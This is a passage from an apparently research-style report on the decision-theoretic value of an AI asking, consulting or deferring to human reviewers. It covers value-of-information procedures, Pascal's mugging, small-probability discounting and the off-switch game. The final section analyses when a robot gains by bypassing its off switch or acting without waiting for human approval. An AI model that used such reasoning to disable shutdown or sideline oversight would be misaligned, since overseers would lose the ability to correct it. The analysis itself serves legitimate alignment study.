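In one pair of cases, the value-of-information procedure asked more questions when the stakes were higher. A correct diagnosis was worth 10, a correct animal was worth 1, and each question cost 0.05. The confidence rule, with a threshold of 90%, stopped after nine medical questions with a wrong diagnosis of irritable bowel syndrome. At that point, the value-of-information procedure still estimated the value of asking at 0.70, so it continued to a thirteenth question and changed the diagnosis to constipation.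 In the animal game, the value-of-information procedure stopped after eight questions and correctly guessed an alpaca, though its confidence was only 55%. The confidence rule would have continued to the seventeenth question before giving the same answer.

Dong and colleagues report that their procedure matched or beat the best-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. They also varied the cost of a question in the combined animal and medical task, using Gemini.

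| Cost per question | Score of the procedure | Best alternative | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | Ask until 90% confident | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | Ask until 90% confident | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | Ask five questions | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | Ask until 50% confident | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | Never ask | 0 |

The comparison favours the alternatives, because Dong and colleagues tried several settings for them and picked the best at each cost. Even so, the result in the last row probably means that the agent overestimated what its questions were worth. An agent that asks only when it expects a net gain cannot do worse on average than one that never asks, provided its probabilities are right. Such errors do the most harm when the cost of asking is high. Dong and colleagues did find that the models' stated probabilities were less accurate in medical diagnosis than in the animal game.

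They call the method parameter-free because it doesn't require tuning a confidence threshold, but someone still has to decide how heavily to penalize a question relative to a mistake. They apply the same penalty to every question and acknowledge this is a simplification, since a real user may lose patience as the questions add up.

The procedure also depends on simulating replies realistically. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, had 19 people answer an AI agent's questions about planning tasks such as vehicle routing and staff scheduling. When the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of the human replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of replies from a language model playing the same role. An agent that expects full and helpful answers will therefore overestimate *V* and may need to ask more questions than it planned.

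Choosing good questions is also difficult. In the same benchmark, many of the facts that changed the best plan had a "twin", a similar fact that made no difference. For example, one vehicle's early return might disrupt the whole schedule, while another's would not matter. Before submitting a first plan, the three models that regularly asked questions uncovered 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of the twins. A fourth model asked almost no questions and learned almost nothing. On the large tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked an average of 11.2 questions and still learned only 37% of the facts that mattered.

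### How the cost changes the decision

*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) shows how the decision to ask depends on *c*, using a simulated robot arm that has failed at a task, for instance by dropping an object. The grip may have been too weak, the object too heavy or its surface too slippery, and each cause needs a different repair. The right repair costs 1, while the wrong one costs 11 because the robot has to undo it and start over.

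The robot can act on its own diagnosis or first ask a person. The person names the right cause 80% of the time and a wrong one 5% of the time. The other 15% of answers are unhelpful, and the robot then falls back on its own diagnosis. If *m* is the probability that this diagnosis is right, the expected costs are:

- acting: *m* × 1 + (1 − *m*) × 11 = 11 − 10*m*
- asking: *c* + 0.8 × 1 + 0.05 × 11 + 0.15 × (11 − 10*m*) = *c* + 3 − 1.5*m*

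The robot should ask when asking is cheaper, which means when

*m* < (8 − *c*) / 8.5

| Cost of asking, *c* | Ask if the robot's accuracy is below |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.59 |
| 6 | 0.24 |
| 10 | never ask |

At *c* = 3, a robot that is right 40% of the time has an expected cost of 7.0 if it acts and 5.4 if it asks, so it should ask. A robot that is right 80% of the time has an expected cost of 3.0 if it acts and 4.8 if it asks, so it should act.

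In this report's terms, the robot defers to any answer that names a cause. Such answers are right 94% of the time (0.80 out of 0.85), so a robot that is more accurate than that does worse by asking, even if asking has no other downside. If it consulted instead, it could keep its own diagnosis after hearing the answer, so asking would not make it do worse.

Pathak and Krishna tested six open vision-language models on this decision. The two they studied most closely diagnosed dropped objects correctly about 32% of the time, which makes asking worthwhile up to a cost of about 5.3, so these two models should have asked at costs of 1 and 3 and acted at 6 and 10. None of the six models adjusted this way. Three asked almost every time whatever the cost, while Llama 3.2 asked in only 19–29% of cases, even when the cost was low. The models' stated confidence could not guide the choice either, because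 it did not indicate when they were right. Pathak and Krishna conclude that designers should base the decision on measured accuracy and stated costs.

Asking was often valuable. For the four models with data, accuracy after one question was between 70% and 81%, close to the person's own 80%. But the person was simulated by a script that named causes in the same words as the robot's list of options. When Pathak and Krishna reworded the replies to sound like a bystander's, such as "it kept sliding right out of the fingers", one model's accuracy fell from 79% to 54% and another's from 77% to 48%. The other two models' accuracy barely changed.

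The robot could also read its force sensors, at a lower cost than asking a person. The best classifier that Pathak and Krishna trained on camera images identified the cause of a dropped object 55% of the time, while one trained on the force data did so 99% of the time. The six vision-language models used the force data much less well, but reading the sensors at a cost of 0.5 was still the best choice for four of them when a question cost 6 or more. So before interrupting a person, an AI should consider whether it can find the answer itself at a lower cost.

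### Sharing one person's attention

A person's time becomes scarcer when several agents rely on her. Wang and colleagues describe two coding agents working for the same user. One needs to know which time zone defines a business day for a sales report, and the other needs to know whether customers may combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Both agents wait for the user to reply, although either answer might be in old records.

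In their model, each agent has to finish some work and obtain one missing fact. In each period it can work, search the records or wait. It can submit its question at any time and carry on while the question is pending. In each period, the person is free with probability *a* and answers at most one question.

Searching becomes less promising with each failure, because the fact may not be in the records at all. Let *g* be the initial probability that it is there, and α the chance that one search finds it if it is. After *k* failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

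*g*α(1 − α)ᵏ / [1 − *g* + *g*(1 − α)ᵏ]

With *g* = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the chance is 30% for the first search, 21% for the second and 4% for the fifth.

Suppose an agent has finished its other work, has submitted its question, and finds that the person is busy. It should search again if

(chance of success) × (cost of her answer + cost of delay per period / *a*) > cost of a search

A successful search saves the person the trouble of answering and saves the agent an average wait of 1/*a* periods. If a search counts as a loss of 0.1, her answer and each period of delay count as a loss of 1 each, and she is free half the time, the agent should search until five attempts have failed.

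The more it costs to interrupt her, the longer the agent should search before asking. With the same figures, it should ask at once if an interruption costs 1.5 or less, after one failed search if it costs 3, and after three if it costs 8.

Wang and colleagues show that an agent can be better off asking sooner when it has other work to do. It can ask and then work while it waits, whereas searching would take time away from that work. An agent with nothing else to do loses little by searching first. In one of their examples, adding one unit of work raises the probability that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%. Letting agents withdraw questions can also lead to more answers from the person while lowering the total cost. The number of questions an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of how well it uses people's time.

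Answering one agent also keeps the others waiting. In another of their examples, the person is always available, and any search shows with certainty whether the fact is in the records.

| Task | Cost of delay per period | Chance that the records hold the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

If only agents A and B are waiting, she should answer A first, because the expected total cost is 6.10, compared with 6.14 if she answers B first. If C is also waiting, she should answer B first, because the expected total cost is then 7.36, compared with 7.65 if she answers A first. A searches the records while she answers B and probably finds its answer, which leaves her free for C. If she answered A first, B's search would probably fail, and both B and C would still need her. Adding C reverses the best order of A and B, so no fixed priority score for each task can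 always give the best order.

Solving the problem exactly becomes impractical as the number of tasks grows, so Wang and colleagues solve each task and each pair of tasks exactly, then use the pairs to estimate how much the tasks delay one another. For two tasks that only the person can settle and that have no other work left, this estimate is the smaller of the two delay penalties multiplied by the average wait of 1/*a*. If she is free half the time, the average wait is 2, so delay penalties of 4 and 1 give an estimate of 2.

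In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, the pairwise method came within 0.07% of the lowest possible cost on average. It cost 18–31% less than simple rules such as always asking or searching once and then asking. It cost about 2% less with four tasks and 12% less with 48 than a method that ignored how tasks delay one another.

The savings came mainly from getting agents to search more and ask less. In a test with language-model agents doing procurement work, a search cost 1.5 and had a 24% chance of success. Searching was not worthwhile for any agent considered alone, so no agent searched under the method that ignored congestion. Agents did search under the pairwise method, because a successful search also freed the person to help the others. When the person was rarely available, this lowered costs by 11% on average, though the results varied widely across only ten sets of tasks.

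The model assumes that every answer is correct and that the controller has accurate estimates of how likely people are to be free and how likely searches are to succeed. Neither assumption is generally true, and in some simulated cases a wrong estimate of a person's availability made the method about 10% more expensive than the best policy.

People can also save attention by reviewing only part of a decision. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, divided the review of scientific papers into ten aspects, such as novelty and soundness. A language model assessed all ten, and people's assessments replaced its own on a selected few. With 20–30% of the human input, this method predicted the papers' final scores about as well as full human review did. In the simplest version of the method, human input on an aspect is worth more when the aspect matters more to the outcome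 and when the AI's assessment leaves more uncertainty about what the human's would be.

### Why judging questions one at a time can fail

Dong and colleagues' procedure stops when no single question is worth asking. That can be a mistake, because two questions may be valuable together even if neither has any value alone.

In the running example, suppose the AI can ask two reviewers, each with *p* = 0.2 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1, and cannot check their answers. The reviewers have insight, and raise false alarms, independently of each other. Each flags 28% of flawed plans and 8% of sound ones. The table covers 10,000 plans, 200 of them flawed.

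| | Flawed plans | Sound plans | Credence in a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before asking | 200 | 9,800 | 2% |
| The first reviewer reports a flaw | 56 | 784 | 6.7% |
| Both reviewers report a flaw | 15.7 | 62.7 | 20% |

After one report, the AI's credence is still below 9.1%, so it would go ahead anyway. Either reviewer's answer alone is therefore worth zero. Two reports raise its credence to 20%, so it holds off. Over the 10,000 plans, this avoids losses of 1,568 and gives up gains of 627, so the two answers together are worth 941, or about 0.094 per plan.

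If the AI always asks both reviewers, it gains as long as each question costs less than 0.047. It does better if it asks the second reviewer only after the first reports a flaw, since otherwise the second answer cannot change what the AI does. It then asks 10,840 questions instead of 20,000, and gains as long as each costs less than about 0.087. Asking in turn can take longer, but only in the 8.4% of cases where the AI needs the second answer.

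An AI following a *one-step rule* considers only the next question. At a cost of 0.05, the first question has a net value of −0.05 under this rule, so the AI asks no one. If the first reviewer had volunteered her warning, the AI would have asked the second reviewer at once, because after one warning the second answer is worth 1.12. With less credible reviewers, the AI needs to look further ahead. At *p* = 0.1, even two warnings are not enough to stop it, and three reviewers together are worth only about 0.007.

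Researchers have long known about this problem. *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (2013) explains that a diagnostic system may stop gathering evidence even when a pair of observations would be worth more than it costs. The paper partly addresses this by evaluating groups of observations when no single one is worth its cost. Krause and Guestrin (2014), in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, prove that observations do not always bring diminishing returns, because a decision-maker may need several before changing its mind. Diminishing returns would guarantee that a method that always picks the best next observation achieves at least 63% of the best possible result, but the guarantee fails without them. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also acknowledge that REVOIR's one-step estimates are short-sighted.

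Expecting free information later can make it worth paying for information now. Aycinena, Elbittar and colleagues (2023), in *Does Free Information Provision Crowd Out Costly Information Acquisition?*, asked students to guess whether a jar was red or blue. In each jar, 60 of the 100 balls matched the jar's colour. Each student saw four balls for free and could pay to see up to five more. A student who has seen three red balls and one blue, with no free balls to come, would have to buy at least three more to change their guess. A student who has seen two red balls, with two free ones to come, might change their guess after buying one, because the free balls could also be blue. As this reasoning predicts, students who already leaned towards one colour bought more information when they expected free balls later.

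Facts in a plan can combine in the same way. In one of the routing tasks that Tang and colleagues built, an unrecorded rule limited each ride to 25 minutes. Learning the rule made no difference to an agent that knew only the records, but an agent that had learned the other hidden facts could do up to 14% worse without it. Learning about one vehicle's early return mattered a great deal by itself, but hardly at all once the agent knew the rest.

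The value of asking both reviewers also depends on how their insights are related. Suppose that either both have insight or neither does, but their false alarms remain independent. The share of flawed plans that both flag then rises from 7.8% to 20.8%, while the share of sound plans that both flag rises only slightly, to 0.8%. Asking both is now worth 0.338, more than three times as much as when their insights were independent.

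If the AI can check reports without effort, one person who sees the flaw is enough, so correlated insight has the opposite effect and makes a second reviewer less valuable. With two independent reviewers, there is a 36% chance that at least one has insight, so their answers are worth 0.72 together. If the two always have insight at the same time, their answers are worth only 0.40, the same as one reviewer's.

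Shared mistakes are a greater danger when the AI relies on trust. Suppose the second reviewer repeats the first one's answer with probability *s*, perhaps because she has heard it, and otherwise judges independently. Asking the pair is worth 0.094 − 0.318*s*, which reaches zero when *s* is about 30%. Above that, the AI would go ahead even after two warnings, so asking is worth nothing. The AI can reduce this risk by asking each reviewer separately, without telling either one that someone else has reported a flaw.

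## Tiny probabilities of human insight and enormous stakes

If the AI can check a reported flaw for free, a reviewer's answer is worth *pqL*, or 2*p* in the running example. When *p* is one in a billion, the answer is worth two billionths, far below the query cost of 0.01. But *pqL* grows in proportion to the possible loss, so a large enough loss would seem to justify asking at any credence above zero. Here, the answer's value reaches the query cost when the loss is 500 million, since 0.000000001 × 0.02 × 500,000,000 = 0.01.

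If this argument works, an AI must consult the people available before every decision with high enough stakes, as long as there is even a tiny chance that they would see something it missed.

### Pascal's mugging

The argument resembles a puzzle about an AI that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky posed in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), named after Pascal's wager on the existence of God. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an enormous number of people unless paid. The number has a very short definition, but even a far smaller number of the same kind is a tower of exponents about 7.6 trillion threes tall.

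Yudkowsky imagined an AI that gives higher probability to simpler hypotheses, meaning those with shorter descriptions. A threat to kill a vast number of people unless the AI pays takes few words to describe, so its probability is tiny but still high enough to make the expected number of deaths enormous. Unless the probabilities of such scenarios cancel exactly, small differences between them will determine everything the AI does. Yudkowsky thought it unreasonable to pay but couldn't satisfactorily explain why.

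The philosopher Nick Bostrom's dialogue *Pascal's mugging* (2009) replaces the threat with a promise. Pascal values the contents of his wallet at one happy day. He thinks there is a one in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep any promise he makes. The mugger then promises him 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The promise has an expected value of 100 happy days, compared with one for the contents of the wallet, so Pascal hands over his wallet.

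An AI that asks at *p* = one in a billion also accepts a sure loss for a tiny chance of a vast benefit. This case doesn't involve magic, because people do sometimes notice flaws. Balfour (2021) makes a similar change to the puzzle in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, where a stranger in a pub asks for a pint and appeals to realistic credences about how everyday acts might affect humanity's long-term future.

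### How a safe default limits the value of asking

The calculation at the start of this section left out what the AI would do without asking the reviewer. With a gain of 10 and a loss of 500 million, carrying out the plan has an expected utility of about −10 million. The AI would hold off, so the reviewer would have no loss to prevent. She could help only by showing that the plan is sound, and the AI would then gain only 10.

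This gives a general limit on what her answer can be worth:

1. Full knowledge is worth *qL* to an AI that would otherwise go ahead, and (1 − *q*)*B* to one that would otherwise hold off. The AI goes ahead when *qL* is the smaller of the two, so full knowledge is always worth the smaller amount.
2. Suppose the AI could also learn, for free, whether the reviewer has insight. It would get the value of full knowledge with probability *p*, and nothing otherwise.
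3. By Good's theorem, this extra information cannot make the AI worse off. The reviewer's answer without it is therefore worth no more than in step 2.

So *V* is at most *p* times the smaller of *qL* and (1 − *q*)*B*, and can't exceed *p*(1 − *q*)*B* however large *L* is. The table applies this limit to a reviewer with *p* = one in a billion and a plan with a gain of 10.

| Possible loss, *L* | What the AI does without asking | Most her answer can be worth |
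|---|---|---|
| 100 | Goes ahead | 2 billionths |
| 490 | Either | 9.8 billionths |
| 500 million | Holds off | 9.8 billionths |
| 1 trillion | Holds off | 9.8 billionths |

Raising the loss beyond 490 does not make her answer more valuable. For her answer to be worth 0.01, the gain *B* would have to be about ten million and the loss at least 500 million. With a gain of 10, the AI should not give up 0.01 to ask anyone whose *p* is below about 0.1%, however large the possible loss.

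Tiny probabilities can still affect whether the AI acts. If it assigns a one-in-a-trillion probability to a flaw that would lose a quadrillion units of value, the expected loss is 1,000 units, so it rejects a plan that would almost certainly have gained 10. An AI that reasons this way may ask few questions but also take few other actions.

### When no option is safe

The limit applies only when holding off is safe. Suppose the AI controls a dam in heavy rain and plans to open the gates. If the plan is sound, holding off lets the dam fail and loses a billion. If the plan is flawed, opening the gates floods a town and also loses a billion, while holding off loses nothing. With *q* still at 2%, the AI opens the gates and has an expected loss of about 20 million.

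Full knowledge would avoid that loss. At *p* = one in a billion, a reviewer whose answer the AI can check for free is worth 0.02, so the AI should ask her if asking costs 0.01.

The argument still fails, however, if the AI has to take her answer on trust. Multiplying every pay-off by a billion multiplies both the value of a correct warning and the harm from a false alarm, so the break-even credence in the original example stays at 28%. At the dam, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1, it is about 83%, because a false alarm would lead the AI to let the dam fail. Even when the stakes are enormous, the word of someone the AI barely trusts is worth hearing only if the AI is almost exactly undecided or that person would almost never raise a false alarm.

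A vast possible gain can also justify consulting a human. If the gain comes from the plan itself, the possible loss must be vast too, since otherwise the AI would go ahead anyway. But a reviewer might point out an option the AI had not considered. If that option is worth a trillion, a one-in-a-billion chance of hearing about it is worth 1,000, and the limit for a choice between two known acts doesn't apply.

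### Accepting that tiny chances can dominate

One response is to accept the conclusion and ask the humans. The underlying view, which philosophers call *fanaticism*, is that any nonzero probability of winning a prize is better than a guaranteed good if the prize is large enough.

Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, argues for this view with a case from Beckstead and Thomas. Someone with one year to live meets the devil, who offers to swap that year for a 0.999 probability of ten happy years, then a 0.999² probability of 100 years, and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and lowers its probability by 0.1%, so each looks like an improvement. After 50,000 trades, the person has about two chances in 10²² of an unimaginably long life and will almost certainly die at once. Anyone who rejects fanaticism must either refuse some trade in the series or deny that a series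 of improvements leads to something better.

Besides seeming absurd, fanaticism can lead to avoidable losses. Kosonen describes a gamble that yields 2ⁿ happy lives if a coin first lands heads on flip *n*. Its expected value is infinite, so a fanatic prefers it to any finite result. Suppose the fanatic holds a slightly better gamble, the same one with one extra life added. Whatever the result, the fanatic will then pay $100 to swap it for a fresh try at the original gamble. Foreseeing this, the fanatic pays $50 in advance to prevent the offer, but could have kept the better gamble for free by refusing every offer.

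A fanatical AI would be right to consult humans about the dam, but anyone could manipulate it by describing a large enough disaster.

### Putting a limit on utility

Another response is to limit how good or bad an outcome can be. If no two outcomes differ in utility by more than *R*, a reviewer's answer is worth at most *pR*. With *R* at one million and *p* at one in a billion, that is 0.001, so the AI should not ask if asking would reduce utility by 0.01. The limit helps only if it is low enough, since with *R* at one trillion the same answer could be worth up to 1,000.

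As Kosonen explains, the standard axioms for expected utility imply that utility is limited, so such limits are orthodox in decision theory. But they have unattractive consequences in ethics. Suppose a coin toss gives a very large number of happy lives on heads and one headache on tails. A second gamble gives far more happy lives on heads and two headaches on tails. If the utility of the lives in the first gamble is already close to the upper limit, the additional lives add almost nothing, and the extra headache can make the second gamble worse.

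A limit on utility also does not always prevent tiny chances from dominating a decision. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, considers a choice between slightly reducing the risk of human extinction and saving one life for certain. If humanity will probably survive and flourish, the world is probably already near the upper limit, so one more life adds very little utility and the tiny reduction in risk can count for more. In the same way, an AI that expected the world to go very well could give almost no weight to the time its questions took from people, and keep asking them about ever smaller risks.

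### Ignoring small probabilities

*Small-probability discounting* means treating probabilities below some threshold as zero when making decisions. Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed it in the eighteenth century. Monton's *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) defends it, arguing that people who maximize expected utility would sometimes end up needlessly "poor and on death's door".

Proposed thresholds for ignoring small probabilities differ enormously. According to Kosonen, Buffon suggested one in 10,000, which was the chance of a 56-year-old man dying within a day. Condorcet suggested one in 144,768, and Monton one in 2 quadrillion. At the dam, the chance that the plan is flawed and the reviewer sees the flaw is one in 50 billion. Buffon and Condorcet would ignore that chance, but it is above Monton's threshold.

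The result also depends on which probability the AI compares with the threshold. The probability of flooding the town is about 2% whether or not the AI asks, and asking lowers it only very slightly. That 2% is not negligible, though a one-in-50-billion possibility may seem so. Tarsney argues that nearly all practical cases are like this. For example, a vote slightly changes a candidate's chance of winning, which was never close to zero. *Tail discounting*, which ignores only the very best and very worst outcomes up to a small total probability, therefore doesn't stop the AI from asking. If it ignores the worst 0.01% of cases, most of the 2% remains, and the AI still asks in order to reduce it.

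An AI could instead apply the threshold to each specific possibility, but then its decisions would depend on how finely it described them. Suppose a reviewer has a 1% chance of noticing a serious flaw, and the flaw could be any of 10,000 equally likely kinds. The AI could describe this as one chance of 1% or as 10,000 chances of one in a million. With Condorcet's threshold, it would take the 1% chance seriously but ignore all 10,000 smaller ones.

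According to Tarsney's summary, Cibinel argues that discounting can avoid fanaticism only by leading to circular preferences. Recasting Tarsney's proof of a related result as a choice about whom to ask makes the problem easy to see. Suppose a plan has exactly one of three equally likely flaws, and each of three reviewers can recognize a different one. The plan is worth 7, asking each question loses 1, and missing the flaw loses 4.

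| Reviewers asked | Result if flaw 1 | Result if flaw 2 | Result if flaw 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Second and third | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Third only | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| None | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Leaving out another reviewer always saves 1 and adds a one-in-three chance of losing 4. Now suppose there are a million possible flaws and a million reviewers, and missing the flaw loses 1,000,001. Leaving out each reviewer still saves 1 but adds only a one-in-a-million chance of the loss. An AI that ignores such small differences in probability prefers to leave out the first reviewer, then the second, and so on until it asks nobody. But asking nobody is certain to leave it worse off by 1 than asking everyone, so it also prefers asking everyone to asking nobody, and its preferences are circular.

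To avoid the circle, the AI must at some point let a one-in-a-million difference outweigh a guaranteed saving. The same construction works for smaller probabilities and larger savings, so the AI cannot ignore all differences below a fixed threshold.

Tarsney prefers a middle position, which allows an agent to have no settled preference between a certain benefit and a tiny shift in probability. The agent lets its earlier choices constrain its later ones. In the example, the AI could leave out one reviewer after another but would have to keep the last one, because leaving them all out would make it certainly worse off than when it started. Tarsney grants that going this far might be unreasonable, but does not think it obviously irrational.

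### How small chances add up

Ignoring a small chance once may do little harm, but an AI can make the same kind of decision a million times. If each decision carries an independent one-in-a-million chance of a disaster that a human would have prevented, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Suppose one plan in 100,000 is flawed, a reviewer has a 10% chance of seeing the flaw, and the AI can check her reports without reducing its payoff. A sound plan gains 10 and a flawed one loses 100,000. Without asking, the AI would go ahead with each plan, because its expected value is about 9. Asking reduces the payoff by 0.01 per plan, or 10,000 over a million plans, and prevents a loss of 100,000 on average. The chance that asking about any one plan reveals a flaw is one in a million, so an AI that ignored chances that small would never ask. An expected-utility maximizer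 would ask every time, whether it considered the plans one at a time or all together.

The chances add up in this way only if they are independent. An AI might instead think there is a one-in-a-million chance that people ever see what it misses. If they never do, they could not have helped with any of the million decisions, so the chance that they could have helped even once is still at most one in a million.

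Regulators face the same problem when they decide which risks are too small to regulate. A National Academies publication observes that it would be little comfort to learn that no single chemical in drinking water poses a yearly cancer risk above one in ten million if there were hundreds of such chemicals. *Against the de minimis principle* (Lundgren and Stefánsson 2020) argues that a threshold either recommends ignoring risks that matter or is unusable for agents with limited information. *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (Stefánsson and Lundgren 2022) restates the objection as a dilemma, because the threshold causes problems whether it is applied locally or globally. An AI that applies it to each decision separately can build up a 63% risk, while one that applies it to the combined risk must predict all its future decisions.

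A defender of thresholds can reply that the AI should judge its policy as a whole. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* makes this reply about seatbelts. It suggests that someone who buckles up for a 500-mile drive is following a general policy against the lifetime risk of dying in a car crash, which it puts at about one in 100. Likewise, an AI could adopt a policy of asking humans about a certain class of plans because the total risk is substantial, and still ignore a one-in-a-billion chance that will come up only once.

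This is a reasonable way to handle repeated decisions, but the AI may not be the only one making them. Kosonen imagines an asteroid heading for Earth and many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of stopping it. If every system's operator ignores that chance, the asteroid hits, though together the systems would almost certainly have stopped it. Many copies of one AI could make the same mistake if each decided that its own question was not worth asking. To avoid this, each copy would have to consider what the others were doing, even when it could not affect their choices.

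Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, argues that when we consider a long series of decisions, we have reason to maximize expected value in each, because all but the most risk-averse agents would prefer that policy for the whole series. This supports asking a human when the series is long enough for the rare benefits to appear. It gives less support when each question has a one-in-a-billion chance of helping and the AI will make only a million decisions, because even asking every time would have a 99.9% chance of never helping.

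### Equal and opposite possibilities

In *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, Avram Hiller and Ali Hasan (2023) try to resist the mugger without giving up expected utility or setting a threshold. In their dialogue, a stranger points out that someone else might give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days for refusing to pay. Pascal has no reason to consider this less likely than the mugger keeping his promise. He had left it out of his calculation only because nobody had mentioned it. Once he includes the many possible rewards for refusing, they cancel the reward for paying.

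Hiller and Hasan therefore ignore a chance when an equally likely and equally important possibility favors the opposite choice, not merely because the chance is small.

An AI with a one-in-a-billion credence in human insight should likewise consider the chance that asking does harm. That harm would have to come from the asking itself, since the AI can check a mistaken warning without loss. For example, the dam might fail during the minute it takes to get an answer, or the question might alert a saboteur. If such a disaster is as large as the one a reviewer might prevent, and its probability is also one in 50 billion, the two possibilities cancel and leave only the ordinary query cost.

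The chances of help and harm must cancel almost exactly, as Yudkowsky warned. If each disaster at the dam would lose a trillion, a one in 50 billion chance of human help is worth 20. A chance of harm 10% smaller takes away only 18, and the remaining 2 is still 200 times a query cost of 0.01. Nobody can estimate such small probabilities to within 10%. Hiller and Hasan answer that an agent with no reason to favour either side should give both the same expected value, even if one is in fact more likely. That is convincing only for an AI with no relevant evidence at all, because at these stakes even a slight reason to favour one side would decide whether to consult a human.

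If an AI thinks a person has a one-in-a-billion chance of seeing what it missed, it may have to say the same of an old manual, another AI system or another minute of its own thought. The AI could try them all, so these alternatives don't cancel the value of asking the person. But if it has time for only one, asking her means giving up an equally good chance elsewhere, and a nonzero credence alone gives the AI no reason to prefer her.

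### What would favour asking a person

Hiller and Hasan allow that small risks count when the evidence favours one side. A frivolous drive is more likely to make the climate slightly worse than slightly better, so the small risk is a reason not to go. The AI therefore needs evidence that asking people is more likely to help than to harm, or more likely to help than consulting something else.

A person's claim to have a vital insight may not be evidence that they have one. Hiller and Hasan point out that someone with the mugger's supposed powers would hardly need Pascal's wallet, so his demand makes his story less likely. Similarly, suppose a stranger tells the AI that its plan will kill billions but won't explain why unless paid. If one in 1,000 people who knew of such a flaw would behave this way, compared with one in 100 who didn't, the message lowers the odds that the stranger knows of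 one by a factor of ten.

An AI could lower its credence in a warning faster than the claimed disaster grows. Kosonen mentions an argument by Baumann that Pascal's credence should fall in this way as the mugger promises more, which would keep the expected value from rising with the promise. But the AI would need a reason for the rate at which its credence fell. In Hiller and Hasan's dialogue, Pascal tries adjusting his probabilities after each new offer and has to admit that he is doing it only to keep his wallet.

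Records of people catching what an AI missed, like those for the human panels in Shi and colleagues' study, are much better evidence. They show that people sometimes help, but they provide no similar evidence for random text or unexplained disasters. Suppose the AI starts with a one-in-a-billion credence that a reviewer has insight, and thinks asking her is as likely to cause a disaster as to help, with equal stakes either way. She then finds a flaw in an old plan, which is ten times as likely if she has insight as if she doesn't. This raises the chance that she will help about tenfold but leaves the chance of disaster unchanged, because she would be no more likely to find the flaw if asking her were dangerous. After enough such successes, the AI could justify asking her without appealing to enormous stakes.

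## When the human's answer should settle the matter

A reviewer can be worth asking even when the AI shouldn't let her decide. If the AI defers to her, her false alarms stop plans it would otherwise have carried out.

### What the AI risks by deferring

An AI that defers to a reviewer with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 heeds every warning she gives. Compared with going ahead without asking her, this is worth, as before,

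2.78*p* − 0.78

When *p* is above 28%, consulting her is worth the same whether or not the AI defers to her, because it would follow her answer anyway. Below 28%, an AI that defers has to act on her warnings, while one that only consults her ignores them and loses nothing.

| Credence in her insight, *p* | Value of consulting | Value of deferring |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | −0.78 |
| 10% | 0 | −0.50 |
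| 28% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Even a high *p* may not justify deferring to a reviewer. The over-cautious reviewer has a *p* of 65%, but she raises so many false alarms that deferring to her loses 0.65 per plan.

An AI that defers also can't use what it learns by checking. If it can check a reported flaw without lowering its payoff and act on the result, consulting a reviewer with *p* = 10% is worth 0.20. If it has committed to following her verdict, it has to hold off even when the check shows that the flaw isn't real, and it still loses 0.50.

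An ideal reasoner that consults a reviewer can always choose to do what the reviewer says, so deferring can't be better for it than consulting unless consulting has a higher query cost. But consulting isn't always possible. An off switch stops the machine whether or not it agrees, so the machine's only choice is whether to leave the switch working.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, model that choice. A robot is considering an action whose value to a human is *U*. The human knows *U*. The robot has only credences about it, but its goal is to do as well as possible by her standards. It has three options:

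- It can act at once, bypassing the off switch, which is worth *U*.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. She then either allows the action, which is worth *U*, or switches the robot off, which is worth 0.

Waiting is a form of deferring, because the robot cannot overrule her. The theorem assumes she is rational, meaning she allows the action exactly when *U* is at least 0. Waiting is then never worse than the other two options, and it is strictly better than both if the robot thinks *U* could be either positive or negative.

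The proof compares waiting with each alternative:

1. If *U* is positive, she allows the action and the result is *U*. If *U* is negative, she switches the robot off and the result is 0. Waiting therefore always yields the larger of *U* and 0.
2. Acting at once gives the same result when *U* is positive but a loss when it is negative. The advantage of waiting is the probability of a negative *U* multiplied by the average loss in those cases.
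3. Switching off gives the same result when *U* is negative but misses the gain when it is positive. The advantage of waiting is the probability of a positive *U* multiplied by the average gain in those cases.
4. Neither advantage can be negative, and both are positive if the robot thinks *U* could have either sign.

The robot's incentive to wait is the smaller of these two advantages. In the running example, waiting is better than going ahead by 2 and better than holding off by 9.8, so the incentive is 2. This is the value of learning for certain whether the plan is sound, which a perfectly reliable human provides.

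The theorem holds however confident the robot is that the action is good, as long as it is not certain. But it depends on the human never making a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and say it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch.

They therefore also consider a human who sometimes errs, mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's credences about *U* follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait is

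σ² × (how steeply her chance of allowing the action rises with *U*, on average) − |μ| × (the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess)

The first term is the benefit of the human responding to the action's real value, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if her interventions were random. A robot that is nearly certain has little reason to defer to a human who errs.

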